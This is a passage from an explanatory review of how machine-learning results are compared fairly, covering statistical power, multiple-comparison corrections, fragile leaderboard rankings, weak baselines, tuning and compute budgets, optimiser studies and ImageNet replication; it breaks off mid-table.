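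In Kotawala's results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, two gaps of similar size required very different numbers of questions to confirm. The models ranked second and third were 1.73 points apart and mostly answered the same questions correctly, so about 780 questions would have been enough. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart but differed on many more questions, so confirming their gap would have taken about 5,800. Their gap also varied between subjects, and allowing for that raises the requirement to about 39,000, more than three times the size of the benchmark. This stricter figure matters to someone who wants to know whether the lead would hold in subjects outside the test.

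Similar arithmetic applies to training runs. If a method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ, the number of runs that each method needs for 80% power to detect a true gain of δ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about five points. With that much variation, confirming a five-point gain would take 16 seeds, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed, so few groups can run enough to confirm small gains on a task this noisy.

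### The best of many results

These calculations assume that researchers ran one comparison and reported it whatever the outcome. Suppose instead that 20 groups each test a new method that is only as good as the old one. Each has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant improvement, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If only groups that find an improvement publish, readers will see a properly tested claim of improvement for a method that is no better than the old one.

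The same thing can happen within one paper when researchers try many versions of a method on the test set and report the best. If they disclose all their comparisons, they can correct for how many they made. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, z has to reach 3.2 instead of 1.96. The z of 2.6 in the earlier example would be significant as the only comparison, but not as one of ten.

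Software now makes such corrections easy. *evalci* (2026) compares every pair of models and corrects for all the comparisons, including any an author might have preferred to omit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis from two models to any number. But no correction can account for undisclosed runs.

Selection affects the old record as well as the new one. The highest published score probably includes some good luck, like the rating of the best of several variants on Chatbot Arena. A new method that is truly, but only slightly, better could therefore fail to beat that copied score.

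### False claims in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often chance could explain claims of a better method. It reviews 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, on classification (for example, whether a scan shows a disease) and segmentation (marking the outline of an organ or tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance.

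For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the winner. They call this the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
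| Median lead | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because each image contains many pixels to classify and so gives more information.

In 86% of the classification papers, the evidence was too weak to bring the probability of a false claim below 5%. This doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. The calculation also depends on how often two methods are right on the same images, which papers don't report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median from their own tests of five network designs on 12 tasks.

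This assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 85% and 84% on 500 test images. If both methods are right on 67% of the images, the higher-scoring method alone is right on 90 and the other alone on 85, and the probability of a false claim is about 35%. If both are right on 83%, those counts fall to 10 and 5, and the probability is about 10%. Neither result is convincing evidence of improvement, but readers can't tell which case applies when a paper reports only totals. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with higher and lower overlaps, and their overall conclusion held.

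The true risk may be higher than they estimate, since the calculation ignores variation between training runs and the effect of picking the best of many models. They calculate that showing a lead of 0.01 would require test sets at least eight times larger for classification and ten times larger for segmentation.

### Which tasks count

When a benchmark averages several tasks, the choice of tasks is another source of luck. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, an eight-task successor to GLUE. Six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with each other. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so their scores were probably close, and rankings of more varied models might be more stable. But researchers who propose a small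 change to an existing design are usually comparing models that are about this close.

Counting a task more than once can also change a ranking. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and then added copies of some benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, but when all benchmarks were weighted equally, they moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average to 0.63 places.

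Oh proposes three checks on a claim that model A beats model B across k tasks. Let δᵢ be A's lead on task i, which is negative if B does better. The effect size divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the leads:

$$d = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta}$$

The win rate is the share of tasks on which A is ahead:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } \delta_i > 0}{k}$$

The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove for A to lose its lead:

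$$\text{BP} = \frac{\text{fewest tasks whose removal makes } \bar\delta \le 0}{k}$$

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three checks, which happens when d is at most 0.2, the win rate is at most 60%, or the breakdown point is at most 20%. Suppose A's leads over B on ten tasks are +12, +3, +2, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −2 points. A is ahead by one point on average, and d is 1.0/4.2, or 0.24, which passes the first check. But the comparison is fragile because it fails the other two. A's win rate is only 40%, and removing the task with the 12-point lead puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is 10%.

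Oh applied the checks to every pair among the top 20 models (or 14, for time series) on ten public leaderboards. Three of the ten are parts of one benchmark for tabular data, and two score the same forecasts in different ways, so the evidence is less varied than the number suggests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each check on four of them:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any check |
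|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (language) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| Time series, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| Time series, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Across all ten, the fragility rate ranged from 39% to 75%. The two time-series rows show that the choice of metric alone can affect this rate, because squaring the errors lets a few bad forecasts dominate the average.

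On every leaderboard, the breakdown point or the win rate alone accounts for most of the fragile pairs, so requiring a model to pass all three checks isn't the main reason for the high rates. Lowering the win-rate threshold to 50% still leaves between 35% and 75% of pairs fragile. The rates depend more on which models Oh compared. On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, but only 20% among the top 60, where many pairs differ widely in quality. New records usually involve models near the top, so the 53% figure is more relevant to most claims.

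One objection is that average scores are good enough for practical choices. An engineer who needs a model for a broad mix of work can reasonably pick the one with the highest average, even if it wins on fewer than half of the tasks. Oh accepts this but argues that being a good choice for one purpose doesn't make a model better in general. Someone who wants a chemistry tutor may choose badly by relying on a model's average over 57 subjects. The objection is strongest when the benchmark's mix of tasks resembles the user's own. In the ten-task example, the average doesn't show that a user who mainly needs the task with the 12-point lead should choose A, while one who never needs it should probably choose B.

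### Detectable and important gains

With enough test items, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. On QQP, which has 390,965 items, researchers can reliably detect a gain of about 0.1 points, which few users would notice. But a small test can miss an important gain. In a screening program for a million people, a one-point gain in accuracy could mean 10,000 more correct results, though a test on 500 images would probably not detect it.

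A confidence interval shows the range of gains that fit the data. In the example with 1,000 items, the paired results give a gain of 2 points with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.5. The new model is probably better, but if differences under one point are negligible, as Rheude and colleagues assumed for fusion methods, the gain could still be too small to matter. With the totals alone, the interval runs from about −1.4 to 5.4, so the new model could be slightly worse or much better. A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that two methods are equal.

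Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that method A would beat method B if both were trained and tested once more. They call the result significant if this probability is clearly above 50%, and meaningful if it could plausibly be 75% or more. If both methods' scores vary independently with the same standard deviation, 75% corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations.

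In simulations, this rule worked better than common practice. Comparing one run of each method and requiring a lead as large as a typical published gain gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold missed about 90%, because random variation no longer lifted smaller gains above it. The proposed rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%.

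The 75% threshold compares a gain with the noise between runs, but it doesn't measure whether the gain meets users' needs. A gain that is small compared with that noise may still prevent many wrong diagnoses, and a consistent gain may be too small to justify using a slower model. Researchers have to set the smallest gain that matters based on the consequences of mistakes in the intended use, ideally before they see the results.

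## What does a controlled comparison require?

A large, statistically significant gap between an old method and a new one can still come from a weak baseline, a longer search for good settings or more computing power. A controlled comparison rules these out by giving both methods the same test, the same resources and equally careful tuning. Much of the evidence that this matters comes from audits in which researchers collected or re-ran published methods and found far less progress than the original papers reported.

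### A common test

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters, usually with extra training afterwards to recover lost accuracy. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected the results of 81 pruning papers but couldn't determine which methods worked best. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most common combination, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 of the 81 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and about another quarter compared it with just one.

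Even papers that named the same setting often differed. "VGG-16" could mean any of several modified networks. Estimates of how many calculations the AlexNet network needs to process one image ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion, so two papers could report different speedups for the same pruned network.

The starting network matters too. Blalock and colleagues trained ResNet-56 twice, with different learning rates, and pruned both copies, A and B, in two ways. Global pruning removes the smallest parameters anywhere in the network, and layerwise pruning removes the smallest within each layer. The two methods did about equally well on copy A, but global pruning was more accurate on copy B at high compression. Many papers try to correct for the starting network by reporting the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. This correction failed here, because layerwise pruning on copy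 B appeared to beat global pruning on copy A, although it never beat global pruning on the same copy.

As of 2020, researchers knew that many pruning methods shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, but not which method works best. Blalock and colleagues recommend testing methods on at least three combinations of dataset and network, with at least five levels of compression for each.

### A strong baseline

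Comparisons on a shared test can still mislead if the baselines are weak, as happened in search-engine research. TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations, produces collections of documents and queries that anyone can reuse. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered the results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on these collections since 1998. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often statistically significant, yet there was little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Many of the baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from that evaluation.

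Suppose the best system on a collection scores 0.30, and three papers each raise a baseline from 0.22 to 0.25. All three improvements may be real, but they don't show whether any of the three ideas would improve the best system. A weak baseline has many faults to fix, and the best system may have fixed them already.

Nearly ten years later, Lin (2018) still saw retrieval researchers measuring their results against cherry-picked comparisons. The JPT news report *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* cites a 2019 meta-analysis that dated the high point of search algorithms to 2009. These findings predate the large language models that search systems now use, so they don't show whether the same is true of search in 2026.

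Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, had a similar problem. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) re-ran seven that used neural networks. According to JPT, six of them failed to beat much simpler, properly tuned methods from years earlier. The result doesn't show how well newer systems would do.

A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gains from AI agents that optimise software. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports that an agent's best version of one graphics-processor program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. It also reports that one configuration gave a 17% speedup on one machine and a 0.5% speedup on another of the same model. A controlled comparison therefore requires timing the baseline again on the machine that runs the new method.

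### Equal backbones and equal tuning

Metric learning trains networks to place similar items close together. Papers proposing a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) often also changed the backbone, the pretrained network on which a method builds. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) measured how well backbones perform before any further training. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, the nearest match was the right species 41.1% of the time with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and claimed huge gains over methods that used GoogleNet.

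Copying baseline scores from earlier papers can exaggerate improvement. The contrastive and triplet losses date from 2006, and many papers reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper that had used only a fraction of the available training pairs and set one parameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers kept citing those scores.

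Musgrave and colleagues then trained everything on one backbone. Each loss got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on the training classes, followed by ten final runs. The table shows how often the nearest match was correct, as a percentage, for six of the fourteen methods:

| Loss function | Year | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 (cars) | SOP (products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.13 | 81.78 | 73.12 |
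| Triplet | 2006 | 64.24 | 79.13 | 72.65 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.69 | 83.56 | 75.89 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.32 | 85.52 | 75.79 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50 | 85.44 | 76.20 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.17 | 78.45 | 72.59 |

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" describes the trend from 2006 to 2019 as a relatively flat line, which is a little harsh. The contrastive loss, from 2006, came first on birds, but it trailed the best loss by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products, and the uncertainty from training runs was only about half a point either way. Two of the strongest losses, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had left them out of their comparisons. By 2020 the field had made some progress, but accuracy had not come close to doubling.

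### How much is tuning worth?

Most methods have settings, such as the learning rate, whose values researchers choose by trial and error. Trying more values raises the best score even if the method is no better, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and that for both of them the true scores of different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The old method runs with an average setting. The new one runs with the best of n settings chosen at random. Its expected lead, in points, is

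$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a single setting scores below x. For n = 50 this gives 2.249, so the new method wins by about 2.2 points on average without being better at all.

| Settings tried | Expected lead over an average setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
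| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first few trials help most. Giving one method 50 trials and the other 5 creates a gap of 1.1 points, but giving them 100 and 50 creates a gap of only about a quarter of a point. A baseline therefore needs a substantial budget, but not exactly the same one as the new method.

This calculation assumes that researchers can see the true scores. In practice they see validation scores, which include luck. If the luck also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winning setting will score about 3.2 points above average on the validation data but only 1.6 points above average on new data. Choosing settings on the test set would therefore add a second false gain.

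Two methods given the same number of trials may still be tuned unequally. Fifty trials can cover one sensitive setting thoroughly but barely explore four. The designers of a new method have also usually spent months adjusting it before the counted trials begin. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, ask researchers to report which settings they searched for each model, over what ranges and with how many trials. Readers can then at least judge whether the baseline was tuned fairly.

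### Equal computing power

Larger networks that train for longer tend to score higher, so a new design should be compared with a network of similar size. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested this in medical image segmentation. nnU-Net is a 2018 system that automatically configures a U-Net, an older type of network, for each new dataset. Many later papers claimed to beat it with newer designs such as transformers.

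Isensee and colleagues ran 19 networks on six datasets with identical splits, each on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, where 100 is perfect. KiTS contains scans of kidney tumours, and AMOS contains scans of abdominal organs.

| Network | KiTS | AMOS | Memory (GB) | Training (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
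| Original nnU-Net | 86.04 | 88.64 | 7.7 | 9 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc M | 86.79 | 88.77 | 9.1 | 12 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc XL | 88.67 | 89.68 | 36.6 | 66 |
| MedNeXt L k3 | 88.25 | 89.62 | 17.3 | 68 |
| CoTr (transformer) | 84.59 | 88.02 | 8.2 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR (transformer) | 81.27 | 83.81 | 13.1 | 15 |

ResEnc M and XL are the same design at two sizes, and the larger one scored 1.9 points higher on KiTS. MedNeXt beat the original nnU-Net by 2.2 points on KiTS, but it took more than seven times as long to train. It scored 0.4 points lower on KiTS than ResEnc XL, which had a similar training time. MedNeXt still beat ResEnc XL on four of the six datasets, by up to 1.4 points, so it may be a real improvement, though a smaller one than the comparison with the original nnU-Net suggests.

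The four transformer networks scored below the original nnU-Net on five of the six datasets, and two of them beat it on the sixth, ACDC. All four were trained from scratch on fairly small datasets, and Isensee and colleagues expect that transformers may do better with more data and pretraining.

The comparison calls for caution because it capped memory but not training time, which ranged from 8 to 233 hours. Isensee's group also maintains nnU-Net and ran most of the competitors inside it, which could favour designs similar to their own. They did test three networks in a rival framework, Auto3DSeg, where a conventional network again came first on most datasets.

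### Changing one component at a time

A new method often combines several changes. U-Mamba added Mamba layers, a recent alternative to transformers, to a U-Net that also had residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), and the U-Mamba paper reported gains over earlier networks. Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and left everything else unchanged. Across the six datasets, the average score was 87.05 with the layers and 87.07 without them, and the largest difference on any dataset was 0.24, so the gains had come from the residual U-Net.

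Pretraining is another component that can take or lose credit unfairly. Atanov, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning*, recommend three extra baselines. The first always gives the same answer without looking at the input. The second is the same network with no pretraining, and the third is a network trained on as much labelled data for the task as possible. If R is a model's average error on the test data, they place it on a scale from 1 (blind guessing) to 0 (the best that seems achievable):

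$$\text{calibrated error} = \frac{R - R_{\text{max}}}{R_{\text{blind}} - R_{\text{max}}}$$

Here R_blind is the error of the blind guess and R_max is the error of the network with the most labelled data. If the errors were 0.90 for blind guessing, 0.50 without pretraining, 0.30 with pretraining and 0.20 for the network with the most labelled data, the calibrated error would be 0.43 without pretraining and 0.14 with it. The network's design and ordinary training would then close 57% of the gap between R_blind and R_max, and pretraining would close another 29%. The share due to pretraining usually shrinks as the task's own training set grows, so one dataset size isn't enough to judge it.

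Components can also interact, as encoders and fusion designs do. With five changes, testing every combination takes 32 configurations, which few groups can run. A smaller experiment adds each change alone to the old method and removes each alone from the new one, which takes 12 configurations including the two complete methods. If a component helps about as much in both tests, interactions probably matter little for it. If it helps in only one, its effect depends on the other components, so a single number is not enough to describe it.

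### A recent case: optimisers for language models

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and papers often claim that a rival reaches the same result twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

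Many of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so one badly chosen setting could account for an entire claimed speedup.

They tuned every optimiser in three stages. For small models, they varied one setting at a time until no change helped. They then identified the settings whose best values depended on model size or the amount of data, and re-tuned only those. For the largest models, they predicted the best values from those of the smaller models.

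To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss (its average prediction error) for each model size, as a function of the number of training tokens D:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss. If the other optimizer reached that loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

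Wen and colleagues found that no rival optimizer achieved a speedup over AdamW of more than 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best speedup was about 1.1. At that size, with the most training data, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten standard tasks, and models trained with Muon, a leading rival, averaged 66.98%. The developers of Soap, another rival, had run a separate search for their baseline's settings, and the speedup of 1.4 they claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

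The timing of the comparison also matters because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse while the learning rate is gradually reduced, as it usually is at the end of training. *ARO* (2026) warns that measuring how soon each optimiser reaches a target loss can favour the new one if its learning rate starts to fall earlier than AdamW's.

Later work disputes how far Muon's advantage shrinks with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used different rules for adapting the settings to larger models. Muon, Soap and a third optimiser then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas with poor rules the advantage quickly vanished. They also explain that such estimates are easily distorted because loss falls very slowly as computing power C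 increases. In one estimate, loss falls as C to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computing power, and a slightly wrong setting can easily create or hide a speedup of 1.4.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) have since found a partial explanation of their own for Muon's shrinking advantage. They again measured a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but the gain rose to between 20% and 30% when they held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. The advantage therefore seems to shrink when Muon is used with its usual settings, but may not shrink for every version of it.

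In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) compared 13 submissions on AlgoPerf, a benchmark with fixed networks and hardware. Each submission had to use one set of settings for all nine tasks, which ranged from speech recognition to predicting the properties of molecules. A variant called Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and what was in effect well-tuned AdamW came second. Muon came sixth, but it narrowly missed several target scores and would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier.

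As of late 2026, no rival has clearly replaced AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) still calls it the standard optimiser for pretraining, although the developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, used a version of Muon. Researchers have, however, changed how they treat the baseline. According to *OmniOpt* (2026), recent studies regard comparison with a carefully tuned AdamW as the test of whether a new optimiser improves anything.

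### Can one protocol be fair to every method?

A shared protocol can disadvantage a method designed for different conditions. FastAP was one of the weakest losses in Musgrave and colleagues' tests, where every method trained on batches of 32 images. Increasing the batch size to 256 brought it level with the others on CUB200 and hardly changed their results. The optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so using one value for both would disadvantage one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns against tuning a new optimiser while leaving AdamW at its defaults, and also against using AdamW's settings for the new optimiser.

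As with language-model set-ups, the remedy is to give every method the same search budget and let each use the settings that suit it. FastAP could then have used a larger batch, as AlgoPerf allows its entrants to do.

Some conditions can't be chosen separately for each method, because they are part of the question being tested. In another optimiser comparison from 2025, Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement, because Semenov and colleagues ran their most thorough tests with far smaller batches, which suit fewer processors. If so, both rankings may be right, and the relevant one for a reader is the one that matches the available hardware. When two methods were designed for different conditions, an informative experiment runs both methods under both sets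 of conditions and reports all four scores.

### A procedure

These requirements fit together in the following order.

1. Fix the claim before running anything, including the baseline, the kind of problem and the smallest gain that would matter. A claim about a loss function requires equal backbones. A claim about a complete system doesn't, but then the loss function can't take the credit.
2. List the evaluation conditions and hold them equal: data, split, labels, preprocessing, backbone, tuning budget, memory, training time and scoring code.
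3. Re-run the old method under its original conditions and check the result against the published score. Antoniou and colleagues did this for GLAM on IEMOCAP before they blamed the protocol for its drop. Chen came within 5% of one published speedup and looked for specific causes where other results differed. If a large difference remains unexplained, the re-run may be faulty, and beating it would prove little.
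4. Run the old method under the new conditions, with the agreed tuning budget, then run the new method there too.
5. Add or remove one component at a time.
6. Repeat the comparison on several datasets, with several training runs and paired tests, and report every result.

Suppose an old method has a published score of 76.0, and a new one scores 82.5 on a different test. When re-run, the old method scores 75.6 under its original conditions and 81.0 under the new ones. The apparent gain of 6.5 points then consists of 1.5 from the method, 5.4 from the conditions and −0.4 from the imperfect reproduction. Without the re-run under the original conditions, the effects of the conditions and the reproduction could not be separated, and a bug in the re-run could be mistaken for an effect of the conditions.

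Datasets for step 6 differ in how well they separate methods. To measure this, Isensee and colleagues divided the variation in scores between methods by the variation in a single method's scores across the five folds. If the ratio is below 1, noise may hide the differences between methods. The ratio was below 1 for BTCV, a popular dataset with 30 scans, while KiTS separated the methods well. Isensee and colleagues also suggest developing a method on one group of datasets and testing it on another, since repeated testing on the same data can gradually fit the method to that data.

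### Cost

The full procedure takes a lot of compute. If every tuning round ran to completion, Musgrave and colleagues trained roughly 10,000 networks: 240 for each of 14 methods on each of three datasets. For large language models, *ARO* says exhaustive tuning takes too much compute to be practical. Researchers usually tune small models and extrapolate instead, but the dispute over Muon shows that the result can depend on the extrapolation rule.

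A small group can narrow its claim. Re-running the single closest competitor on two datasets supports a modest claim about those datasets, and is better evidence than a table of fifteen copied scores. Groups can also share baselines. Blalock and colleagues published ShrinkBench, a library of standard pruning methods, networks and training routines. Isensee and colleagues released versions of nnU-Net for three memory sizes, so later researchers can pick a competitor that matches their hardware.

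### When nobody can re-run the old method

Sometimes an earlier method can't be rerun because its code is missing, its training data are private or the model is closed. If the old paper's test set is public, the best option is often to run the new method under the old conditions. The published score is then a legitimate baseline, provided that the old paper describes its data, split and scoring precisely enough to follow. A new paper that follows the old protocol exactly will also repeat any flaws in it, such as choosing the final model on the test data, and should point them out.

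If the test isn't available either, researchers can ask the original authors for the model's predictions, which can be rescored and compared item by item. Ulmer and colleagues recommend publishing predictions with every paper for similar reasons. Researchers can also rebuild the method from its description. If their version scores lower than the published result, they should report both scores, because a poor reconstruction is a weak baseline.

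Researchers can test a closed commercial model on the same questions as their own model, using the same harness. But they can't retrain it, remove a component or check whether its training data included the test questions. The comparison is therefore between two complete systems on a particular date, and it can't show which part of either system caused the difference in their scores.

When a controlled comparison isn't possible, researchers can at least label each result with the training behind it. *Supervision Levels Scale (SLS)* (Damen and Wray, 2020) proposes tagging results with three numbers from 0 to 5, for the pretraining, the type of labels and the amount of training data. In a 2020 competition on recognising actions in kitchen videos, two teams tied for third place with 40.00% accuracy. Their tags, 1-3-4 and 5-3-4, differed only in pretraining, because the second team had used private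 data that other researchers couldn't use. The tie is therefore not a comparison of methods alone, but the tags don't measure how much the private data helped, so they don't prove that the first team had the better method. They also rely on authors' own reports and leave out extra modalities such as sound.

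## What can still be learned from results measured under different conditions?

An old score can still be useful even if nobody can reproduce it. Researchers have measured how scores change when a test changes, and readers can use those measurements to judge how wrong a comparison across tests could be. Some differences between scores are larger than that possible error, but most of the small gaps in results tables are not.

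### Rankings are more stable than scores

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. They then ran existing models on both test sets without retraining them. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the models, with their ranks among all those tested:

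| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

These models lost 10 to 13 points each, but their order hardly changed. Across all the models, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

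$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

The slope is above 1, so a lead on the original test became a slightly larger lead on the new one. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where models lost 3 to 15 points and the slope was 1.69.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. If years of repeated testing had fitted the models to the original test images, the newer models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were harder, though they can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score about equally.

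A small change in how test photos are selected can make a test harder. Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The sets differed only in how often annotators had agreed that a photo showed the named object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original level of agreement, fell by 3.2 points on photos that at least 70% of annotators had accepted, and rose by 2.1 points on the photos with the most agreement. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks since AlexNet.

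Those models had all learned from ImageNet, so their stable order might not hold on other data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this by building a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible. It is the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 training images for each, but shares none of the same classes. They used software to choose images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers, from scratch on this dataset, with the same tuning budget for each.

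The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, so the improvements from one design to the next were not specific to ImageNet. Accuracy rose from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best design on ImageNot, and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, a ratio of about 1.5 on both.

However, the nine designs were milestones, and several of them are far apart in accuracy. The ranking of close competitors is harder to predict. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping error bars. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which scores models against corrected ImageNet labels, finds that accuracy under the old labels closely predicts accuracy under the new ones for the weaker half of the models, but less closely for the stronger half, which is where new records come from.

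Model rankings change more when the new task is less like the old one. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which rankings did not fully transfer to some small, older image datasets. *LOVM* (2023) shows that ranking vision-language models by their ImageNet scores misses real changes in their order across datasets.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that the stable model rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order of the top models. Language models also differ in how much of their training data resembled the test, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. The article suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

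### Why stable rankings don't rescue copied scores

Both ImageNet experiments evaluated every model on every test. If model A beat model B on the first test, a reader can expect A to beat B on the second. When a score is copied from an earlier paper, the reader has only A's result on one test and B's on the other, and so has no ranking of the two models on either test from which to predict the other.

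The results above show how misleading it can be to compare scores from different tests. PNASNet scored 72.2% on the new test and VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the original, so comparing those figures would put VGG-19 ahead by 2 points. When both are scored on the same test, PNASNet leads by 9 to 10 points. Likewise, the best design's 60% on ImageNot is only 3 points above AlexNet's 57% on ImageNet, which would make a decade of research seem to have achieved little.

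Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why order can survive when scores don't. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of a test's images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, a classifier's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

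On any one test, μ and σ are the same for everyone, so the classifier with more skill scores higher. Suppose that A has a skill of 1.5 and B a skill of 1.0, and that σ is 1 for both tests:

| | Easier test (μ = 0) | Harder test (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 86% | 76% |
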